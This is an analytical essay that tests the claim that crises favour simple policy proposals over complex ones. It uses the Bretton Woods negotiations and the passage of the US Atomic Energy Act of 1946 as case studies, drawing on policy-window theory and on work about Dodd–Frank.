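# Complex policy packages that passed in crises

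## The claim that crises favour simple proposals, and what would refute it

A policy package is a set of linked provisions that a legislature adopts in a single vote or states adopt by signing a single agreement. Some of the most intricate packages of the past century followed crises. The Bretton Woods agreements, reached in 1944 after the Depression and during the Second World War, set rules for money and lending between states. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a civilian commission within a year of Hiroshima. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 rewrote American financial regulation after the banking collapse of 2008.

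These cases are hard to reconcile with the common view that governments in a crisis are more likely to adopt a simple, easily explained proposal than a complex one. The usual reasoning is that nobody has time to read or negotiate a complex one.

Whether the claim is true matters partly because crisis laws last. The legal scholar Romano notes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial from investment banking it had imposed in 1933, and eight years to free even the smallest firms from an auditing requirement it imposed in 2002. The claim also matters to people preparing for future crises. Those now drafting detailed treaties on artificial intelligence have to decide how much detail to prepare, and much of their work may be wasted if crises favour simple proposals.

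### The argument, premise by premise

The argument is that a shock shortens the time for decision and focuses attention on one problem, so decision-makers choose what they can understand and explain to the public. On this view, the simple proposal also wins because a detailed text gives opponents more clauses to object to, and each objection takes time. The writers discussed below each make only part of this argument, and several who accept its first steps reach a different conclusion.

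Discussions of this claim often start with the economist Milton Friedman. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, in a passage that *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reprints, he argued that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his and his allies' task as developing alternatives and keeping them available. He did not say in the passage how simple those ideas have to be. To conclude from his argument that crises favour simple proposals, one has to add that short ideas are easier to keep in circulation than long ones, which he did not claim.

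The political scientist John Kingdon gave the fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US federal politics. He described three streams that develop largely separately: problems competing for the government's attention, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and interest-group pressure. When the three meet, a policy window opens, a limited period in which a blocked proposal can pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call this opportunity "often fleeting" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a recent restatement of the framework. Policy entrepreneurs, people who spend their time and reputation promoting a policy, use the window to link their proposals to the current problem.

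Kingdon strongly supports the premise about time. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2018) quotes him as writing that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". He took this as a reason to prepare proposals in advance. Specialists draft a proposal, amend it after criticism and float it again, a process he called "softening up"; in the extracts from his book collected in *Garbage Can*, he says that it often takes years. If the drafting and much of the arguing happened before the shock, then shortage of time counts against new proposals, whatever their length. A complex off-the-shelf draft, meaning a text or worked-out plan that existed before the shock, may be better placed than a simple idea that came after it.

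Simplicity is also absent from the tests that later users of the framework apply to proposals. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026), a review of this literature for the Brookings Institution, lists technical feasibility, fit with prevailing values and an acceptable cost to the budget. Signé comes closest to the simplicity claim when he says that the strongest proposals are easy to implement. But a long text can be easier to implement than a short one if the extra pages tell officials what to do.

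Romano attributes the hurry to legislators' desire to be re-elected. The press and the public demand a response, and "doing something" is easier to explain to anxious constituents than doing nothing. Her argument doesn't support the simplicity claim, because it compares passing a bill with passing none, not a short bill with a long one. One of her main examples of a law passed under this pressure is the lengthy Dodd–Frank Act.

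Psychology provides the best support for the premise that policymakers have limited understanding. Cairney draws on that research to describe policymakers who can attend to only a tiny part of their responsibilities and who rely on emotion, habit and gut instinct for the rest. That premise seems safe, but the step from limited understanding to a preference for simple texts is weaker. *Is Dodd-Frank the Biggest Law Ever?* (McLaughlin, Sherouse and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same limits of time and cognition and concludes that members of Congress had little chance to understand Dodd–Frank thoroughly before they passed it. It quotes Senator Christopher Dodd, one of the law's two namesakes: "No one will know until this is actually in place how it works." The paper is critical of the law and argues that legislation passed in this way will work badly. If it is right about how the law passed,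 however, the simplicity claim has a serious problem, because a shortage of time may stop legislators from reading a long bill and so remove one of the obstacles to passing it.

Simple arithmetic gives some support to the premise about objections. Suppose that each provision of a bill has a 1 per cent chance of provoking an objection that defeats the bill, and that these chances are independent. A bill with n provisions then survives with probability 0.99^n, which is about 90 per cent for ten provisions and 37 per cent for a hundred. Real provisions are not independent, and some attract votes that the bill would otherwise lack. Signé reports research by Johannesson and Qvist on entrepreneurs who advance a proposal in small steps, so that decision-makers commit themselves to each piece before they can see the full scope of the change. Entrepreneurs would hardly do this unless visible scope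 drew opposition. The same research describes entrepreneurs who divide up attention so that the controversial parts of a proposal escape scrutiny, and an intricate text presumably makes that easier.

A crisis can also weaken the objectors. Cairney cites work by Hall on Britain, where a deep enough crisis discredited both the old ideas and the people who held them, removing the usual need to soften up a proposal and show that it was feasible. But Cairney also observes that policymakers often settle on vague solutions during a window of opportunity. British "prevention" policy, which aimed to shift public services towards earlier intervention in people's lives, won enthusiastic support with little discussion of how to deliver it. A vague proposal offers few clauses to attack. The simplicity claim seems to hold here, although the policymakers adopted something closer to an intention than a policy.

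### What "complex" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "complex", which can mean that a proposal is long, contains many separate decisions, leaves many decisions to others, needs many parties to agree, or is novel. A proposal can be complex in one of these senses and simple in the rest.

Length is the easiest measure of complexity to count and probably the least informative. Romano compares four American financial statutes: the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 (31 pages), the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 (37), the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a run of corporate accounting scandals (66), and Dodd–Frank (848). Dodd–Frank is thus about 27 times as long as the Federal Reserve Act. These figures are rough, as her own footnote shows. The two older statutes have narrower page margins, which makes their counts too low relative to the newer ones. Dodd–Frank also runs to 2,319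 pages in the double-spaced format of an official bill, 2.7 times the count Romano uses, and the press often cited that longer figure. Romano is surely right that no correction for margins would close a gap this wide. Even so, the short laws made large changes, since the Federal Reserve Act set up a central bank and Glass–Steagall split the banking industry in two for over sixty years.

A long modern statute should be compared with others of its time before being called extraordinary, because the average word count of acts of Congress rose between the early 1980s and the early 2010s, according to figures reproduced by McLaughlin and colleagues. They also describe a better measure from Li and colleagues, who counted the conditional statements in the US Code, the collected federal statutes, reasoning that a law becomes harder to follow as its "if" and "unless" clauses multiply. By this count,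 a short law full of exceptions would score higher than a long schedule of payments.

The number of separate decisions in a package is closer to what negotiators face. Dodd–Frank has sixteen titles, and its provisions cover the supervision of very large banks, debit card fees and the reporting of minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, among other subjects. A member of Congress who cared about only one of these had to vote on all of them together.

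Delegation means that a law or treaty requires decisions but leaves an agency or international body to make them later. In the United States this usually takes the form of rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute's instructions into binding regulations. Published counts of delegated decisions differ, as page counts do, even though counting decisions sounds more rigorous. McLaughlin and colleagues cite an early count for Dodd–Frank of 243 rulemakings and 67 studies, and a July 2016 progress report that counted 390 rulemaking requirements. Romano, using a law firm's 2011 tally, gives 400 rulemakings and 87 studies. The statute was the same throughout, so the counters evidently differed about what counts as one requirement.

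The number of parties matters most for treaties, where each state can refuse to join, but having many parties doesn't always rule out a detailed agreement. Cairney notes that most countries agreed to the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control but carried it out very unevenly, so getting many governments to sign seems to have been easier than getting them to comply.

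Novelty depends on the audience. Dodd–Frank gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau an unusual design, funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations by Congress. The corporate governance rules in Sarbanes–Oxley were new as federal law but familiar as proposals, since their advocates had pressed for them for some time. This kind of advance advocacy, known as softening up, makes a proposal less novel but no shorter. A long text made of familiar parts may be easier for a legislator to assess than a single page proposing a kind of institution nobody has seen.

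All of these measures apply to the text that people vote on, not the message used to sell it. Cairney treats the two as separate skills. Successful policy entrepreneurs tell a simple, persuasive story about the problem and have a technically workable solution ready. The Obama administration presented the 848 pages of Dodd–Frank as "the most far reaching Wall Street Reform in history", which a voter could understand without reading the statute. Some people who say that crises favour simple proposals may mean only that a proposal needs a simple message. That weaker claim is quite possibly true, and intricate laws with plain slogans are no evidence against it. This section addresses the stronger claim that the text itself must be simple.

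### The acute phase and the aftermath

"In a crisis", like "complex", is a loose phrase. It can refer to the acute phase, the days or weeks after a shock when harm is still spreading and decisions cannot wait. It can also refer to the aftermath, which may last months or years, when the shock still drives the agenda but there is time to draft and bargain. Congress passed Dodd–Frank almost two years after the worst weeks of 2008, but McLaughlin and colleagues treat it as crisis legislation because the recession was still fresh in people's memory and the recovery was weak.

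Time is short in the acute phase because the harm is spreading, and in the aftermath because attention is fading or an election is approaching. Legislators can often extend the deadline in the aftermath. The premises about haste and limited understanding fit the acute phase much better.

Research on policy windows gives some reason to expect the two periods to produce different results. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues with two windows, one in which a proposal reaches the agenda and another in which a government decides on it. Øvald revised this model in 2024 and argued that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and that bargaining over the content comes later. Neither model is specifically about crises, but if they apply there, a crisis could favour simple commitments without favouring simple laws to fulfil them. For example, a government can promise in one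 sentence to regulate the banks and then spend a year and a half writing the law.

A defender of the simplicity claim could therefore restrict it to the acute phase of a crisis, and Bretton Woods, the Atomic Energy Act and Dodd–Frank would then not count against it. But most major statutes and nearly all treaties take longer than a few weeks to settle, so the narrower claim would be of little use to anyone drafting one. Its proper test would be the emergency laws that legislatures pass within days of a shock.

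### What would count against the claim

A case is a real counterexample only if the text was already complex, in whichever sense is at stake, when decision-makers voted on it or signed it. A brief statute that instructs an agency to write rules may lead to thousands of pages of regulation, but the legislators who passed it approved something simple, because the text itself settled little.

The shock must also have put the proposal on the agenda, which is hard to establish. Birkland, whose work Signé summarises, found that dramatic events do not automatically open policy windows; much depends on whether the harm has a clear cause and whether organised groups are ready to act. Howlett found in a quantitative study of Canadian politics, cited by Cairney, that elections were the most frequent source of windows. The banking collapse of 2008 and the election of a new president came within weeks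 of each other, so it is difficult to separate their contributions to Dodd–Frank. The best evidence that the shock mattered is that the proposal had failed, or gone nowhere, before it.

Finally, the decision must have been made under time pressure. An intricate law that a legislature works out slowly does not count against the simplicity claim, even if a disaster first suggested it. Signs of pressure include a fixed deadline, skipped or shortened procedures, and statements at the time from participants who feared that the chance would pass. This requirement is hard to meet together with the demand for an intricate text, because every extra month makes such a text easier to produce and weakens the case as a counterexample. Few cases will fully meet all the conditions, and the three main ones meet them to different degrees.

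Even a clear case would not settle the matter, because the claim is about likelihoods. It holds that governments adopt a larger share of simple proposals than of complex ones after shocks, and a list of successes gives only the numerator of each share. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments adopted 8 complex packages and 24 simple measures after a series of shocks. If advocates had proposed 16 complex packages and 48 simple measures, half of each kind passed and simplicity made no difference. If they had proposed 80 complex packages and the same 48 simple measures, the same successes would mean that only a tenth of the complex packages passed, against half of the simple measures, and the claim would look strong.

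Many proposals fail, but historians record these failures badly, and many are dropped before anyone drafts a bill. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2013) points out that attention can shift dramatically to a new problem without policy changing, because policymakers must also be willing and able to solve it.

Research on how policies spread among the American states comes closest to comparing rates. *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* examined 27 criminal justice policies between 1973 and 2002 and found that a policy's complexity was among the attributes that affected its chance of adoption. *Policy Diffusion Speed*, a replication study that used a database of state policy innovations, found that salience, the amount of public attention an issue draws, speeds the adoption of complex policies less than that of simple ones, and may even slow complex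 policies down. Shocks draw public attention, so this finding supports the simplicity claim, but the support is limited. The size of the effect differed substantially among the datasets that make up the database, and the studies concern the ordinary business of state legislatures, not their responses to great shocks. Collections of policy innovations also tend to leave out ideas that no state adopted, which could bias the results. The replication tried one re-weighting of its sample to allow for this kind of bias, and its main results held.

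Simple proposals also fail, and a fair test has to count those failures. Early in 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, published a blueprint for reform that included merging the two federal agencies that oversee securities and derivatives. The merger was easy to explain, but as McLaughlin and colleagues recount, Dodd–Frank kept both agencies and divided the market in privately traded derivatives between them, which was more complicated. Neither the failed merger nor the passage of Dodd–Frank can establish how often simple or complex proposals succeed. Nobody has a full count of the proposals that governments did not adopt after great shocks, so the practical substitute is to compare each success with a similar failure, preferably one from the same years whose advocates used the same means.

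## Drafting in advance: the Bretton Woods agreements, 1941–1944

Drafting in advance succeeded for the Americans in the Bretton Woods negotiations but failed for the British. During the same years, officials from both countries drafted detailed plans for the postwar monetary system before they began to bargain. The agreement of July 1944 followed the American plan much more closely, although the British plan was in some respects better designed.

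*The Bretton Woods Debates* (Mikesell 1994) is a memoir by a participant in the drafting. Mikesell joined the US Treasury in September 1942, worked on the American plan and advised one of the committees at the conference. The memoir is candid, but he published it fifty years later, and he was in the Middle East while the two governments settled their last differences over the text they took to the conference.

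### Two plans written separately

A country that buys more abroad than it sells has to pay the difference in gold or foreign currency. When its reserves run low, it may devalue its currency or restrict payments to foreigners, and many countries did so in the 1930s. American officials believed that these policies had helped cause the war. Both plans proposed an international body that would lend to countries whose reserves were running low, so they could keep their exchange rates stable and their trade open.

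The British plan began as a reply to German propaganda. Hirai (2018), in *Keynes as a Planner and Negotiator*, traces it to November 1940, when an official at the Ministry of Information asked the economist John Maynard Keynes to counter a German scheme for a "New Order". Keynes approved of part of the scheme, and in September 1941 he wrote two memoranda that led to a more elaborate system of his own. He kept revising it. The volume of his papers that reprints the *Joint Statement by Experts on the Establishment of an International Monetary Fund* lists drafts of 4 August, 28 August and 9 November 1942, the last written after talks with the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth.

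In mid-December 1941, a week after Pearl Harbor, US Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked his director of monetary research, Harry Dexter White, for a proposal. White produced an outline in about two weeks. He had probably begun work earlier, since a colleague, Frank Coe, later dated the first outline to the summer or early autumn of that year. Neither Keynes nor White had seen the other's proposal when he drafted his own.

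Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, which would in effect be a bank for governments and have its own currency, bancor. Each country would have a quota. A country in deficit could automatically overdraw its account up to that quota, and a country in surplus would receive a matching credit in bancor. The Union would charge both debtors and creditors whose balances grew too fast, to press both to correct the imbalance. White proposed an International Stabilization Fund. Members would pay gold and their own currencies into the Fund and buy the currencies they needed from it. The Fund could lend no more dollars than the United States had paid in, unless it acquired more by borrowing or selling gold.

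White's first complete draft, from the spring of 1942, went far beyond this. It would have let the Fund disapprove of a member's monetary or price policies and would have committed members to start lowering their trade barriers within a year. A companion bank would have financed a raw materials corporation, and its members would have had to subscribe to a "magna carta" of human rights. President Roosevelt did not want other governments to see the draft until his administration had studied it. In May 1942 a cabinet committee set up a technical committee under White, with officials from the State Department, the Federal Reserve and other agencies. White readily gave up the parts that encroached on other departments, including the trade clauses, and his deputy, Edward Bernstein, drafted the revisions. Objections to the proposal therefore came early and in private, when White could still meet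 them by cutting provisions. By the time formal talks with other countries began in the spring of 1943, the American agencies were defending a single text.

### Why the American plan became the basis

The two governments published their plans in early April 1943, after newspapers had begun to describe them. American officials had two objections to the Clearing Union. The first was the amount of credit the United States might have to extend. Keynes had suggested quotas equal to 75 per cent of prewar trade, which came to about $38 billion for the world. If the American quota was $8 billion, the other quotas would total $30 billion. In the worst case, every other country would overdraw to its limit and spend the money in the United States, which would then hold $30 billion in bancor. White had in mind an American contribution of $2.5 to $3 billion, about the size of a fund the Treasury already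 held and could pay in without asking Congress for an appropriation. Defenders of the British plan replied that the worst case was unrealistic, because other countries would run surpluses too and the United States could limit its own.

The other objection to the Keynes plan was that American bankers and Congress were unfamiliar with the principle of a clearing union. This gives the simplicity claim some support, if complexity means novelty. Yet Mikesell lists several technical advantages of the Keynes plan. Under White's plan, for example, a country could not readily use a surplus with one partner to settle a deficit with another.

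Drafting in advance was probably not decisive. *Why White, Not Keynes?*, a study of White's economic papers, attributes the outcome to the superior economic position of the United States and to White's own views, which were more multilateral than Keynes's and put more weight on monetary discipline. Britain would need American money after the war. Three years of drafting put Keynes in a strong position to demand changes, but not to get his plan adopted against the wishes of the main lender.

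### From the Joint Statement to Atlantic City

Experts from nineteen countries discussed the plans in Washington in June 1943, and Canada offered one of its own. The British and Americans then agreed to write a joint statement of principles. They held nine meetings between 15 September and 9 October, by which time the British had given up on the Clearing Union and were trying to amend White's Fund. Four matters remained open when the meetings ended: how much gold members would pay in, how freely they could draw on the Fund, how far they could change their exchange rates without permission, and when they had to repay. When the two sides published the Joint Statement on 21 April 1944, they had settled all of these except how freely members could draw.

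Officials wrote the statement, which filled only eight pages in the U.S. Treasury's edition (1944). The Chancellor told the House of Commons that, apart from Keynes, those who wrote the British side were all Treasury staff (Hansard, 1944). In the *Statement of Marriner S. Eccles, Chairman of the Board of Governors* (1944), the chairman of the Federal Reserve welcomed it as an agreement among technical experts of 34 nations. *Outline of Principal Points To Be Covered in Discussion* (1944), an official briefing note from June, recorded that no government was formally committed but that in practice they all were, except that Congress could refuse to ratify. It recorded some discussion of the proposed bank but no agreements on it.

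Officials from sixteen countries joined the Americans at Atlantic City in the second half of June to prepare the conference, and proposed about seventy amendments to the texts. Mikesell recalls that US Treasury economists spent much of the meeting writing memoranda against these amendments and were more interested in criticising proposals than in examining their merits. The meeting made more progress on the bank. The British and other delegations had written a new version of the bank plan, the "Boat Draft", on the voyage across the Atlantic. Under it, members would pay in only a fifth of the bank's capital and the rest would guarantee its debts. The Americans accepted this. Schuler and Canning, in *Just Before Bretton Woods*, their edition of the meeting's documents, argue that the World Bank might never have existed without the draft agreed there.

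### Three weeks in July

Delegations from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944. White chaired a commission on the Fund, Keynes one on the bank, and Eduardo Suárez of Mexico a third on other forms of financial cooperation. According to Bernstein's *Reflections on Bretton Woods*, four committees worked on the Fund, each taking the relevant parts of the Joint Statement and the alternative provisions that delegations had submitted. The American delegates and their chief technical and legal advisers met every morning to instruct their representatives on the committees. A special committee handled the questions that the commission could not resolve, and a drafting committee turned the results into articles.

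Mikesell calls Bretton Woods "a drafting meeting" and its commissions a facade of democratic procedure. American technicians staffed the secretariat and also advised the American delegation, so they could keep unwelcome proposals out of the text. British, American and Canadian delegates quickly rejected most motions that conflicted with the Joint Statement. Bernstein gives the conference more credit, noting that many different details can embody the same principle. Both men worked for White, and delegates from smaller countries might give a different account.

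The hardest bargaining concerned quotas, which determined how much each country paid in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. In April 1943 White had asked Mikesell for a formula that would give the United States about $2.9 billion and Britain about half of that, with the Soviet Union just behind Britain and China fourth, a ranking Roosevelt had approved. After four days and dozens of trials, Mikesell found one that came close. It added together 2 per cent of national income, 5 per cent of gold and dollar holdings, 10 per cent of average imports and 10 per cent of the largest variation in exports, then raised the total by the ratio of exports to national income. The formula still did not put China ahead of France, so the Treasury adjusted their quotas by hand.

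White told Mikesell not to reveal the formula used to set the quotas. When more than half the delegates on the quota committee objected to their figures, Mikesell spoke for twenty minutes about the method without disclosing the formula. The conference leaders then dealt with the larger countries privately, one at a time. France, whose quota was $450 million compared with China's $550 million, never accepted the result. Preparing the figures in advance allowed the committee to finish on time, but secrecy about the formula caused much of the mistrust.

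Probably only a small minority of delegates understood the whole text, which the committees divided by subject, though the exact number is unknown. Mikesell thinks the issues were too complex for representatives of 44 countries to have negotiated without the earlier talks. The chairman of the quota committee had not learned the history of the quotas. A Russian-born Federal Reserve economist described the Soviet delegates as caught between "the firing squad" and "the English language". Keynes complained that the Treasury's lawyers had written the articles in Cherokee. Most delegations could sign without following every clause because they trusted the experts or had little power to resist.

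### What the articles meant for one country

The original *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), in the US Statutes at Large, run to twenty articles and five schedules. Each member paid part of its quota in gold and the rest in its own currency. The gold portion was 25 per cent of the quota or 10 per cent of the member's official holdings of gold and dollars, whichever was smaller. With a quota of $100 million, the size of South Africa's, a country that held $400 million in gold and dollars paid $25 million in gold and $75 million in its own currency. One that held $150 million paid $15 million in gold and $85 million in currency.

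A member borrowed by using its own currency to buy other currencies from the Fund. The Fund's stock of the borrower's currency could not grow by more than 25 per cent of the member's quota in twelve months or exceed 200 per cent of the quota in total. The Fund started with $75 million of the first country's currency, so that country could buy $25 million of other currencies a year, and $125 million altogether in five yearly purchases. Since it had paid in $25 million of gold, its net credit was $100 million. The net credit was the same for any gold payment, because a member with the same quota that paid in *g* million dollars of gold could buy 200 − (100 − *g*) = 100 + *g* million.

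Purchases that restored the Fund's stock of the country's currency to 75 per cent of the country's quota did not count towards the annual limit. If other members had bought some of the currency and the Fund's stock had fallen to $65 million, the country could therefore buy $35 million that year.

The Fund charged 0.75 per cent on each purchase, or $187,500 on $25 million. It also charged interest on its holdings of a member's currency above that member's quota, at rates that rose with the amount and with how long the Fund had held it. If a country bought $25 million during a year and its reserves did not change, it normally had to repay $12.5 million by buying back its own currency with gold or convertible currency, provided that this left its reserves no lower than its quota.

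The member also had to declare a par value, a fixed value for its currency in gold or dollars. It could propose a change only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", and only after consulting the Fund. The Fund could not object if the new change and all earlier ones came to no more than 10 per cent of the initial value, so a member whose currency started at 25 cents could devalue it to 22.5 cents on its own judgement. For a further 10 per cent, down to 20 cents, the Fund could object but had to answer within 72 hours if the member asked it to. For larger changes, it could take longer. The Fund had to approve any change if satisfied that it was necessary, and a member that ignored an objection could lose its right to borrow.

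Much of this came from the earlier drafts. An American draft of 8 October 1943 already contained the limits of 25 and 200 per cent, and much of its wording survived. Bargaining also added clauses, for example to the exchange-rate rule. White had first proposed requiring three-quarters of the votes for any change, which would have given the United States a veto. Other governments refused, and the graduated rule replaced his. The articles also exempted changes that did not affect other members' international transactions. The Soviet Union, where the state controlled trade, had asked for such freedom, but it never joined the Fund.

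### What the drafters left open

Though precise elsewhere, the drafters left several large matters vague or postponed them. The most important was when countries had to stop restricting payments. During a "transitional period" after the war, a member could keep its restrictions until it was satisfied that it could manage without them, and the articles set no end date. After five years, a member that still had restrictions had to consult the Fund about them every year, but the Fund could press it to remove them only in exceptional circumstances. Britain had refused to promise more without knowing how it would pay its way after the war, and under the articles the Fund was not meant to finance reconstruction. The American economist John Williams argued in *The Bretton Woods Agreements* (1945) that the timing of the Fund's adoption should depend mainly on solving Britain's problems outside it.

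The scarce-currency clause covered the case where members wanted more of one currency, most likely the dollar, than the Fund could supply. The Fund would declare the currency scarce and ration it, and members could then restrict dealings in it. This contradicted the general ban on discrimination between currencies. White defended the clause by telling other delegations that the Fund would never need to declare the dollar scarce, but did not explain how it would avoid doing so.

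The right to borrow was also unclear. Keynes had wanted it to be automatic up to a limit, while White had wanted the Fund to be able to refuse. The articles entitled a member to buy currency that it said it needed, but they also let the Fund restrict a member that used the money contrary to the Fund's purposes. They did not define "fundamental disequilibrium". At the British Treasury's wish, the Joint Statement had left out the large sterling balances that other countries had built up during the war. The duties of the executive directors and the location of the headquarters were not settled until a meeting at Savannah in March 1946, where the Americans imposed their decisions.

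Some of these gaps caused problems later. The main Western European currencies did not become convertible until the end of 1958, and until then much of the Fund's machinery had little use. Mikesell judges that the Fund was "largely irrelevant" for its first fifteen years. He attributes the creation in 1950 of the European Payments Union, a separate body that cleared debts among European countries, to White's failure to provide for such clearing. It is harder to blame the open-ended transition for the delay in convertibility, because countries short of dollars could hardly have met a fixed date. Insisting on one might also have kept Britain from signing.

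### How much pressure there was

Bretton Woods clearly meets one of the three conditions for a counterexample, the one about the text. The articles were intricate when the delegates approved them, despite their gaps.

Bretton Woods also seems to meet the condition that the shock put the proposal on the agenda. Bitsen, in *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders*, lists international economic conferences in 1920, 1922, 1927 and 1933 that were in many ways failures, the last during the Depression. Economic distress alone had not produced an agreement. The war led both governments to start drafting, and it made the other Allies dependent on the United States.

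The case is weakest on the condition about time pressure. Thirty-four months passed between Keynes's memoranda and the conference, and American officials repeatedly chose delay. In July 1942 Dean Acheson of the State Department opposed calling a general conference before talks with Britain and other large countries, and formal talks began only the following spring. White feared that time would run out, and wrote in 1942 that it would be "ill-advised, if not positively dangerous" to reach the end of the war unprepared, but nobody knew when the war would end. The three weeks at Bretton Woods were a real deadline, though mainly for turning settled principles into articles. The Fund is therefore good evidence that preparation can get a complex text through a short final stage, but it offers little support for the idea that governments can work one out in a hurry.

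The World Bank's charter was closer to a decision made under pressure than the Fund's was. British and American negotiators had spent only one day on the bank in the autumn of 1943, and serious talks between governments did not begin until Atlantic City, about five weeks before the Bretton Woods conference ended. As the conference closed, the Soviet Union was still refusing to subscribe more than $900 million. White obtained permission to raise the American share from $2,750 million to $3,175 million to help fill the gap, and at the final session Morgenthau announced that the Soviet Union had accepted $1,200 million. But the negotiators had American drafts more than two years old to work from, and fewer disputes to settle than they had over the Fund.

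## Rewriting in committee: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

At Bretton Woods, American officials got most of their prepared draft adopted. American officials also had a draft ready for the control of atomic energy, but Congress set it aside within months and passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act came largely from a Senate committee that began work only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

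### The War Department's draft

Work on a law began a year before Hiroshima. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, wrote a proposal with James Conant and Irvin Stewart for domestic legislation. Conant took it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that September. In the spring of 1945 the government set up the Interim Committee, a secret group that advised President Truman on the bomb and postwar controls. In June the committee asked one of its members, George Harrison, to prepare a bill, and he gave the job to two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury.

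Royall and Marbury, both lawyers, started from the 1944 proposal and the structure of the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb. They wanted experts in charge, with as little political interference as possible. Their draft set up a commission of five civilians and four military officers, who would serve indefinite terms and whom the president could remove only on limited grounds. An administrator and a deputy would run the organisation day to day, and four boards of technical experts would advise on military uses, industry, research and medicine. The commission could acquire property, run plants, carry out research and regulate every form of nuclear energy.

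The military seats divided the Interim Committee. Its notes record that Bush and Conant wanted only civilians, while Royall thought that strong military representation would make "prompt Congressional action" more likely. Harrison suggested that a separate military board would probably protect the services' interests well enough. Royall's forecast was wrong, since suspicion of the military did much to stop the bill.

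Secrecy also kept other agencies from criticizing the draft early, as they had White's monetary plan. Royall and Marbury could not consult even the Attorney General until after Hiroshima, only weeks before the bill reached Congress. Accounts conflict on whether other agencies approved the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the affected agencies did, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had. The State Department objected that it was still trying to work out an international agreement on atomic energy.

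### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima, Truman asked Congress for legislation. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill the same day. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, held it up in the Senate.

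Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to the bill. It allowed the administrator and the deputy to be serving military officers, and critics expected the two to dominate the part-time commissioners. It also set heavy penalties for security breaches, though accounts of the maximum prison term vary between five and ten years.

The scientists also complained that the bill was too vague. It instructed the commission to promote the general welfare and the advance of science, but a group from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories called these instructions "unimplemented" because the bill gave no means of enforcing them. This fits poorly with the simplicity claim, because these opponents attacked the bill for lacking clauses.

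The scientists also objected to May's haste. The physicists Edward Condon and Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey were among those who called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby members of Congress. TIME, in *THE ATOMIC AGE*, reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, and that May's committee had received many protests and begun to overhaul the bill. May added a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard and his colleague H. L. Anderson warned that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago scientists also recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to argue against the bill.

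The scientists' new federation had only a small office in Washington and one secretary for its campaign, but it soon gained large allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation. Not all scientists opposed the bill. Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

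The critics had influence partly because legislators had few other ways to judge the bill. Few members of Congress understood nuclear energy, there were no precedents, and the parties had not taken sides. Many legislators turned to people who seemed to understand the subject instead of looking for a proposal simple enough to follow. Those people wanted a different bill that was no simpler.

By the end of 1945 Truman had also withdrawn his support for the bill. John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, had given him an analysis that criticised it for placing too little emphasis on research into peaceful uses.

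### The McMahon bill

Vandenberg tried and failed to create a joint committee of Congress to take over the subject. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat who had entered the Senate that January, created a special Senate committee instead and became its chairman in October. Its members spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics and its possible uses, with Condon as their adviser. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill, S. 1717.

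Accounts differ on who wrote the Act. The National WWII Museum credits the committee. The Atomic Insights article *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* names Byron Miller as one of the people most responsible for writing the law and getting it passed. Miller published a history of the law, *A Law Is Passed*, in 1948.

The new bill provided for five full-time commissioners, with no exception for serving officers, and put much more weight on research and openness than the May–Johnson bill did. McMahon presented the choice as civilian versus military control, which was somewhat unfair because the May–Johnson bill also provided for a form of civilian control. Both bills were intricate, but this simple slogan helped the new one displace May–Johnson.

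Truman endorsed most of the bill in a letter to McMahon dated 1 February 1946, which the Truman Library (1946) reproduces. He asked for a commission made up entirely of full-time civilians, though he preferred three members to five. He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. He also wanted private firms to have access to patents on devices that used atomic energy, in return for reasonable royalties, and scientists to have "genuine freedom to conduct independent research".

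Two weeks later a second shock changed the bill. On 16 February news broke that Igor Gouzenko had defected from the Soviet embassy in Canada and that Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, at which Groves revealed that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Conservative members of Congress then tightened the bill's controls on information and changed the title of the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Spending months on a complex bill gives a committee time to improve it, but events during those months can also change it in ways its sponsors do not want.

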